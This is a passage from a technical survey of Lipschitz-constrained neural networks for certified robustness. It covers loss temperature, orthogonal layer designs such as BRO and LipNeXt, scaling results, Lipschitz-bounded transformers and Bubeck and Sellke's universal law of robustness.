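where $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. The factor $\tau$, which *Pay attention to your loss* calls the temperature, is 1 by default. Two images 0.212 apart can have scores of at most $\pm0.106$ in a 1-Lipschitz network if they are to be equally far from zero. At $\tau=1$, the network then gives the correct class a probability of only 0.53, and the loss is 0.64, barely below the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero. At $\tau=100$, the same scores give a loss of 0.000025. Since $\tau f$ has a Lipschitz constant of $\tau$, raising the temperature has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger constant.

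A low temperature also changes which classifier has the lowest loss. When $\tau f$ is small, the loss is close to $\log 2-\frac12\tau y f(x)$, so training maximises the average signed score. An image just on the wrong side of the boundary then adds very little to the loss, so training can misclassify it if that moves many others slightly further onto the correct side. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, the function with the highest average score misclassifies almost half of the inputs. With a high temperature, a misclassified image has a large loss and a safely classified one has almost none, so accuracy improves.

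With a suitable temperature or margin in the loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Another 1-Lipschitz network fitted randomly assigned CIFAR-100 labels to 99.96% accuracy. The constraint did not prevent it from learning an extremely complicated boundary, but high accuracy on random labels doesn't require wide margins.

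Training an unconstrained network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, so the network has no fixed temperature. In an MNIST experiment from the same paper, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

Chiron and colleagues use this equivalence to choose the constant automatically. A calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8. The usual fix for an overconfident network is to divide all its scores by a number $T$ after training, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), instead finds the best $T$ on held-out images after each epoch and divides the permitted Lipschitz constant by it. This tightens the constraint when the network is overconfident and relaxes it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant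 settled near 35 from every starting value tried between 0.01 and 10.

The table gives the results for several fixed constants and for LiST. During training, the loss subtracts the offset from the correct class's score, so that score has to exceed the others by a wider margin.

| Lipschitz constant | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 (%) | Certified, radius 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
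| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Relaxing the constant from 1 to 4 improved all three accuracies, so the tightest constraint was not the best for robustness. Beyond 4, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. LiST without an offset yields well-calibrated probabilities, but it certifies far fewer images than a constant of 4. Its certified accuracy is uncertain, because another experiment in the paper with the same final constant gives 25.8%. The best constant for calibration also depends on the amount of data, and it fell to 5.2 with only 1,000 training images.

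The loss therefore determines how a network trades off accuracy and robustness, and a poor choice can make the constraint look much more harmful than it is. But no setting in the table comes close to adversarial training on both measures. Even at a Lipschitz constant of 128, where almost no certificates remain, clean accuracy is four points below the unconstrained network's 93.0%. All the constrained networks in the table use the same architecture, so a larger one might do better.

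## How large do Lipschitz-constrained networks have to be?

A larger network might recover some of the clean accuracy that the 18-layer constrained networks of Chiron and colleagues lost, but size helps a 1-Lipschitz network less than an ordinary one. No layer may stretch the difference between two inputs, so later layers cannot restore what an earlier one shrinks. If each of 32 layers passes on 95% of a signal, only 19% reaches the output. Depth therefore helps only if the layers preserve lengths almost exactly.

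### Building layers that preserve length

The Parseval penalty pulls a weight matrix towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Most later designs train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute the layer's weights $W$ from it, using a formula whose result always meets the constraint. Two such formulas start from $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric (transposing it flips its sign):

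$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad W=e^{A}=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots$$

The formula on the left is the Cayley transform. The exponential is orthogonal because its transpose, $e^{-A}$, is also its inverse, and a similar cancellation shows that the Cayley transform is orthogonal. For a 2-by-2 matrix $A$ with $a$ and $-a$ off the diagonal, the exponential rotates the plane by $a$ radians and the Cayley transform rotates it by $2\arctan a$.

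The exponential is an infinite series, so a program must truncate it. With $a=1$, stopping after the squared term gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%, and ten such layers would triple a vector's length. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use this series with one extra convolution per term, so a tighter guarantee takes more computation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning that the truncated layers may exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1.

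Their own layer, the block reflector (BRO), needs no series:

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

Here $V$ has fewer columns than rows. Like a mirror, the layer reverses every direction that the columns of $V$ span and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves lengths. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as $V$ has columns, which saves time and memory. One BRO layer can't produce every orthogonal map, since a mirror can't rotate the plane by 90 degrees, but two in a row can.

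Convolutions are harder, because orthogonalising a kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and BRO versions therefore work on the Fourier transform of the layer's input. If the convolution wraps around at the image edges, it acts on each spatial frequency separately, through a small matrix that mixes the channels. The layer is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. This approach requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, along with complex arithmetic.

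Other layers settle for near-orthogonality. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert divides column $i$ of a free matrix $P$ by

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}} .$$

The entries of $P^\top P$ are the dot products between columns, so a column that overlaps with others is divided by a larger number. Prach and Lampert proved that the rescaled matrix never has a spectral norm above 1. For two columns of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, rescaling changes the singular values from 1.22 and 0.71 to 1 and 0.58, so the layer meets the constraint but shrinks one direction. Orthogonal columns avoid this shrinkage, so training for wide margins brings the columns close to orthogonal, although the loss function has no term for it.

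The convex potential layer (CPL) is the residual layer $x-\tau W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ with $\tau$ set to its upper limit, $2/\|W\|_2^2$, so a single large singular value of $W$ makes the whole correction small. The SLL layer avoids this by giving each unit its own divisor, computed from the same sums as in AOL.

Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of convolutional layer in one CIFAR-10 architecture, with generated images added to the training set. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their norms reached 78.1%. The weakest design had two convolutional layers instead of twelve because more did not fit in memory. The choice of layer may therefore matter mainly because it limits how large a network can be trained.

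### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dispense with the free matrix. Each weight matrix $X$ starts out orthogonal, and every training step multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity:

$$X\leftarrow X e^{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Because the steps are small, the series can stop early. When the square root of the sum of squared entries of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses $I+\Delta+\frac12\Delta^2$, which stretches no vector by more than about two parts in ten million. Larger steps get more terms. Once per epoch, the program replaces $X$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error. The extra work per update is at most five matrix multiplications. Without the correction each epoch, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

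These updates apply to matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. To mix information between neighbouring positions, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Before the shift, an orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the channels so that each block shifts different combinations of them, and $R^\top$ undoes the mixing afterwards. The block ends with a second orthogonal matrix and a β-Abs activation. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with these shifts, 62.2% without shifts and 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

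Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a wrap-around convolution on one channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Their proof has a gap, and the statement fails for kernels as wide as the image. On a row of four pixels, the kernel $(\frac12,\frac12,\frac12,-\frac12)$ preserves every length. For kernels less than half as wide as the image, a short argument proves the theorem. A linear map that preserves lengths keeps perpendicular images perpendicular. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, are perpendicular, and the convolution turns them into two shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, some shift would leave exactly one pixel where both copies are non-zero, so they would not be perpendicular.

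### What more parameters buy

Each LipNeXt block has two square matrices, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the depth times the square of the width. Hu and colleagues varied the depth and width on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certifying at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. The two networks in each row of the table have about the same number of parameters.

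| Parameters | Width (depth 32) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Depth (width 2048) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

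Increasing the number of parameters sixteenfold raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points when the network was made wider and by 4.4 points when it was made deeper. Each doubling of the parameters through width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off, while the gains from depth stopped at 64 layers. The advantage of width is less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports 26.8% for the network with 128 layers and width 2048, but 28.9% for the same network in a comparison of designs with a billion parameters. In that comparison, a depth of 32 was best, but every depth from 8 to 128 came within 1.4 points of it.

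LipNeXt's main predecessors on the full ImageNet set are LiResNet, a residual network that penalises the norms of its layers, and BRONet, by Lai and colleagues. CHORD LiResNet, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, adds eight orthogonal dense layers near the output.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
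| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 6.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but it has about 40 times as many parameters and a different design. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points. Training on two million generated images added 3.1 points for BRONet, which brought it within half a point of a LipNeXt 23 times its size, though LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so it isn't known whether doing so would add to LipNeXt's gains.

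They trained separate networks for a radius of 1. Certified accuracy at that radius was 14.2% for LiResNet, 21.1% for LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion. LiResNet was probably a weak baseline here, since its clean accuracy was 18.8%, less than half of LipNeXt's 41.0%.

Training remained practical, with an epoch of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt taking the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of this speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which made LiResNet unstable and which BRONet's Fourier transforms can't fully use. Brau and colleagues caution that, with 16-bit arithmetic, whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

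### Underfitting, overfitting and loose certificates

Extra parameters help only if the network was too small. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports that LiResNet stopped improving at around a dozen blocks and 512 channels, though it still couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. The paper suggests that slack in each layer's bound compounds with depth, so more blocks mostly add regularisation. Adding eight ordinary dense layers near the output raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%, and adding sixteen raised it to 73.7%. Making the eight layers orthogonal and residual gave 75.6%, and using more and better generated images gave 78.1%.

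Lai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for underfitting. They bound a network's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well it can fit random labels, by its Lipschitz constant divided by the required margin, times the average length of the images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.2 to certify a radius of 36/255, and a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7, so the bound is about 140. Since the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't limit capacity here. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly after 3,000 passes, which also suggests that the usual underfitting comes partly from training.

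Still, the idea behind their logit annealing loss is useful. The loss shrinks the contribution of images that already have a wide margin, so training concentrates on the others. On ImageNet, it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% without extra parameters.

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 show a different problem. The table compares LipNeXt's certified accuracy at three $\ell_2$ radii with that of a smaller BRO network.

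| Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps becoming more robust on the training images but becomes less robust on new ones. The larger network may instead have traded robustness at the wider radius for clean accuracy, as constrained networks do when the temperature or offset of their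 loss changes. Certified accuracy on the training images would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter network raised its certified accuracy by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255, which favours the overfitting explanation. With these images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters helped at every radius. The paper has no result for the 64-million-parameter network with generated images, so it does not directly show that they reverse the earlier loss. On CIFAR-100, the larger network was better at all three radii even without generated images.

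The extra data may also help a network that underfits. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* found that training on generated images alone gave 75.4% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% for real images alone and 78.1% for a mixture of three generated images to one real. The paper suggests that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less capacity to memorise outliers and has more left for a smooth decision boundary. The gain could also come from the generated data being more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

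Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the gap between them limits how much loose certificates can explain. The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, so even perfect certificates could raise certified accuracy by at most 11.0 points. For the largest ImageNet network, the limit is 15.8 points. Its clean accuracy is 57.0%, which is 27 points below that of the ordinary Swin Transformer used to test gradient penalties. Better certificates can't reduce that difference, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on them.

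### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

RobustBench's $\ell_2$ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.5, or 128/255, which is larger than any CIFAR-10 radius in the LipNeXt paper. On that leaderboard, a 2023 network that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially, partly on generated images, has about 95.5% clean accuracy and about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt is within three percentage points of that clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is only 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255.

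A version of CHORD LiResNet tuned for larger radii allows a comparison at exactly 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 74.3%, and it certified 52.2% of test images, about 33 points below the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. This gap compares a lower bound on robust accuracy (certified accuracy) with an upper bound (accuracy under attack). Chiron and colleagues ran the same attacks on both kinds of network at this radius, and the adversarially trained one led by nine points, but their networks were much smaller. Hu and colleagues report no attack results for LipNeXt, so the share of the gap that comes from its certificates is unknown.

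Other certificates do better at this radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lists a randomised smoothing method that removes the added noise with a diffusion model and certifies 65.5% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The smoothing guarantee typically allows a 0.1% chance of error. At a radius of 1, CHORD LiResNet nearly matched the smoothing method, certifying 35.1% against 35.5%.

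The certified accuracy of CHORD LiResNet was higher than the accuracy that earlier 1-Lipschitz networks kept under attack. Even with perfect certificates, those networks would have had lower certified accuracy than CHORD LiResNet, so their certificates were not the main problem.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

LipNeXt adapts the overall layout of LiResNet. Its shifts follow ideas from transformer-era networks, but it leaves out attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) keep attention and limit the size of its inputs. They divide the dot products between tokens by the dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a finite constant as long as the tokens stay small. They also replace each residual sum with a weighted average, remove layer normalisation and cap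 the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

They tested this on language models with 145 million parameters, which predict the next token of text from the internet. The table gives their prediction accuracy for several caps on the weight norms.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
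| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduces accuracy by nearly half. Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much training text and a bound far too large for any useful certificate. The bound is so large because weight norms above 1 allow the tokens to grow from layer to layer, and the Lipschitz constant of attention depends on their size. In practice the tokens hardly grew. The largest activation in the network with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so the network is probably much smoother than its bound implies. The same architecture without the caps on weight norms diverged during training.

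Smaller models sacrifice less performance when their Lipschitz constants are constrained. A small transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. The bounds in all these experiments apply to the largest root-mean-square change to any token, so they are not comparable with the $\ell_2$ constants of image classifiers.

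*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) adapted an image transformer that replaces attention with channel shifts. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, it reached 73.6% clean accuracy and 65.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 87.0% and 78.1% for CHORD LiResNet. Menon and colleagues list both networks at 49 million parameters, though Lai and colleagues count 83 million for CHORD LiResNet. To compensate for dropout, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor below 1 at test time. Unless they also scale the network itself by the same factor, the certified accuracies are too high.

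CertViT, an earlier vision transformer in the same comparison, uses a form of attention based on distances between tokens, which has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.1%, slightly above LipShiFT's, but it certified only 33.1% of the images there and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) derives its layers from gradient flows, as CPL does, and cites a 1-Lipschitz attention layer built in a similar way.

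## How many parameters does smooth fitting need?

LipNeXt was still improving at two billion parameters, more than a thousand per training image. By the usual count, fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, because $n$ equations need $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them with a smooth function can take $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the input dimension.

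Their theorem concerns $n$ training inputs, scaled to a typical length of about 1, with labels $y$ between $-1$ and 1. The labels contain noise, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly from the inputs. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label at a given input, averaged over the inputs. Take a family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters, such as all the weight settings of one network design. With high probability over the training data, every function in the family whose mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

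$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the input distribution. Bubeck and Sellke call the result the universal law of robustness.

For CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3072$, the square root $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 55 for a network with one parameter per image, 12 for a million parameters and 1 for 154 million. The theorem limits what a family of a given size can represent, so it applies to every training method.

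### Isoperimetry and the proof

The law needs an assumption about how the inputs are spread out. A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant $c$ if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 0 .$$

A smooth function of many inputs is then nearly constant. With $L=1$, $c=1$ and $d=3072$, the chance that $f$ is more than 0.1 from its mean is below one in two million. Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ per input and uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube of diameter 1 satisfy the condition. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

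The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of $1$ and $-1$ that the function must match exactly. A function $f$ chosen before seeing the data has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two label values. By isoperimetry, $f$ takes that value at a random input with probability at most $2\exp(-d/2cL^2)$. With $L=10$, $c=1$ and $d=3072$, this bound is about $4\times10^{-7}$. About half of the 50,000 training images carry that label, and $f$ must match them all, so the chance of a fit is at most about $10^{-159{,}000}$.

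The probability that any of $N$ functions fits is at most $N$ times the probability that a single one does (a union bound), so in the example $N$ must be at least about $10^{159{,}000}$. A family with $p$ parameters has infinitely many members, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid hardly changes the function. With 100 steps per parameter there are $10^{2p}$ functions, so $p$ must be at least about 80,000. In general, $\log N$ is roughly $p$, and the fit fails unless $p$ is at least of the order of $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

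The proof needs one more step when labels mix signal and noise. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its predictable part and the noise $z_i$. They show that any function whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise, with the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ at least $\eta/4$. A fixed smooth function rarely correlates this strongly, so the union bound applies as before.

### A construction with $n(d+1)$ parameters

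The factor $d$ is not an artefact of the proof. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, provided that $n$ grows no faster than a power of $d$. Bubeck and Sellke fit the labels by putting a bump of height $y_i$ at each training point. With cone-shaped bumps of radius $\frac12$, the function is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\max\big(0,\;1-2\|x-x_i\|_2\big) .$$

The cones don't overlap, so $f$ matches every label and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2, whatever the labels are. Specifying $f$ requires the $d$ coordinates and the label of each point, or $n(d+1)$ numbers in total. For CIFAR-10 that is $50{,}000\times3{,}073$, or about 154 million.

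Projecting the inputs onto $k$ dimensions first reduces the number of parameters to about $nk$, but it also scales the distances between points by $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$. With $k=100$, the CIFAR-10 parameter count falls to 5 million and the constant rises 5.5-fold. Varying $k$ matches the law's tradeoff over the whole range from $p=n$ to $p=nd$, up to logarithmic factors.

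### How smooth is a constant of 1?

The 154 million parameters buy a constant of about 1 for inputs of length about 1, which is far smoother than the usual attack radii require. Suppose that each of the $d$ numbers in an image varies independently with standard deviation $s$. A typical image, measured from the average image, then has length $s\sqrt d$. A score of $1$ or $-1$ at every training image certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ if its slope is $1/r$ per unit of pixel distance, which is $s\sqrt d/r$ in the law's units. Putting this into the law, without its constants and logarithms, gives

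$$p\;\gtrsim\;n\,\Big(\frac rs\Big)^2 .$$

The dimension $d$ cancels out of the formula. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the formula gives 16,000 parameters for a radius of 36/255, 200,000 for 0.5 and 800,000 for 1. The factor of $d$ would return only at a radius of 14, the length of a typical image, but the class distances that Risse and colleagues measured rule out full robustness beyond 1.8, where the formula gives 2.6 million parameters.

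Real photographs vary mostly in a few directions, along which a smooth function can change a lot, and this lowers the number of parameters required. Tight clusters raise it, because the relevant $s$ is then the spread within a cluster, and a fivefold smaller spread makes the required number 25 times larger. Bubeck and Sellke similarly note that a sphere of radius $\rho<1$ behaves as if it had $d/\rho^2$ dimensions. The almost perfect certificates of Prach and Lampert's network on the CIFAR-10 training set are therefore not evidence against the law, even if the network had far fewer than 154 million parameters.

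The proven constants are weaker still. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the theorem with every constant written out, and its lower bound is

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\eta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},\qquad Q=p\log\frac{48WJ}{\eta}+\log\frac{16}{\delta} .$$

Here $W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, $J$ limits how fast the function changes with them, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For CIFAR-10's $n$ and $d$, with random labels and the most favourable values of $W$, $J$ and $c=1$, the bound guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only for families with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter didn't try to optimise the constants. So $nd$ describes how the number of parameters needed scales, but nobody has proved that a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 needs $nd \approx 154$ million parameters.

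### Label noise

The law fails without noise. If the label is simply the first coordinate of $x$, the function $f(x)=x_1$ fits any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no adjustable parameters. For well-separated image classes without label errors, the class-distance scores are also smooth and accurate. The number of parameters a network needs to represent these scores depends on the shapes of the classes, which $n$ and $d$ don't determine.

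*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If two classes are labelled $\pm1$ and labels are flipped at random at that rate, $\sigma^2$ is $4\times0.033\times0.967$, or 0.128. A perfect fit has $\eta=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\eta/\sigma$ is 0.36. The required number of parameters scales with the square of this factor, so it falls to about an eighth of that for random labels.

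Bubeck and Sellke suggest a looser reading, in which $\sigma^2$ stands for the hard part of the problem, such as the ordinary test error of a good model. They believe that a law without noise may exist, but expect that proving it would require analyzing how networks learn. On either reading, the law does not apply to a network that does not fit the noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early would prevent a network from fitting them, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarial training. LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, so the law may not apply to it.

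### Weights of any size

The union bound works only if rounding the parameters leaves a manageable number of functions, so the theorem limits the size of the weights to a power of $n$ and $d$. Without a limit, a single real number can encode a choice among any number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that uses one trainable number to select a function from a list of $2^{2^d}$. The network matches at least three-quarters of up to $2^d/100$ random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$. For $d=50$ and the maximum number of labels, that is around 350, while the law would require about 24 million. The activation is a complicated function that they could not write down explicitly.

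This loophole doesn't apply to networks stored on a computer. With 16-bit weights, a network of $p$ parameters has at most $2^{16p}$ settings, so $\log N$ is at most about $11p$ however large the weights are. The law then holds with $p$ replaced by $11p$.

The question remained open for two-layer networks, the simplest case. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ to fit generic data, however large its weights. Such a network has $p \approx md$ parameters, so this rate matches $\sqrt{nd/p}$. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for every continuous piecewise linear activation, including ReLU, when the inputs are drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution.

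Shmalo's proof counts functions without regard to the weights that produce them. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, and units that share a surface merge into one. At a typical point on such a surface no other unit bends, so the jump in slope there equals the merged unit's coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't have a jump larger than $2L$, so every merged coefficient is at most $2L$, even if the original weights were enormous and cancelled one another.

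The result is about the number of distinct surfaces, so duplicate units don't help. Shmalo also gives a ReLU network with $2n$ hidden units that fits random points in high dimension with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, the network has about 307 million parameters, twice as many as the cones.

The argument does not cover smooth activations because they have no kinks. The function $(\tanh(x+h)-\tanh(x))/h$ stays smooth as $h$ shrinks, while its output weights of $\pm1/h$ grow without limit. For general activations, Shmalo proved the law only for networks with at most three hidden units.

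### Depth, pruning and distillation

For a network with $D$ layers, Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which decreases with depth when the number of parameters is fixed. The factor $D$ appears only because the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can grow exponentially with depth. If that product stays below some power of $n$ and $d$, the lower bound barely depends on depth. In 1-Lipschitz networks the product is at most 1, so the lower bound gives no reason to prefer depth over width. Consistent with this, LipNeXt gained more from width.

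Training a large network and then shrinking it doesn't avoid the law either. In the theorem, a network with only $s$ non-zero weights out of $p$ has an effective parameter count of about $s\log p$, however those weights were found. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

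To apply the law to real images, Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension. They justify this partly with a theorem that, for data on a surface with enough positive curvature, the law holds with the dimension of the surface as the effective dimension. It is unknown whether photographs lie on such a surface.

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison of the law with MNIST experiments highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law's estimate of $nd$ parameters is roughly one to ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The ranges overlap, and one parameter per image would have been a worse guess. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the assumed effective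 dimension spans a factor of ten and the estimate leaves out the law's constants.

Those networks also faced $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the theorem uses the $\ell_2$ norm. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law for $\ell_\infty$. The theorem's lower bound already applies to the $\ell_\infty$ constant, because a perturbation's largest change to any pixel never exceeds its Euclidean length, so a function's $\ell_2$ constant is never larger than its $\ell_\infty$ constant. The bound may be far too low, though, since for a gradient spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels the $\ell_\infty$ constant is 28 times the $\ell_2$ constant.

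"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in networks trained for robustness in 2021. The estimate multiplies the 14 million images by their effective dimension, a rough guess that is a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 numbers in each image. The paper suggests that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small.

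The estimate is probably too high. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measured dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would make $nd$ only 560 million. The ImageNet set that robustness researchers use has about 1.2 million training images, so Bubeck and Sellke's reasoning would give roughly one to nine billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt falls within that range, but it certifies only 41% of test images at 36/255.

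### Data that do not satisfy isoperimetry

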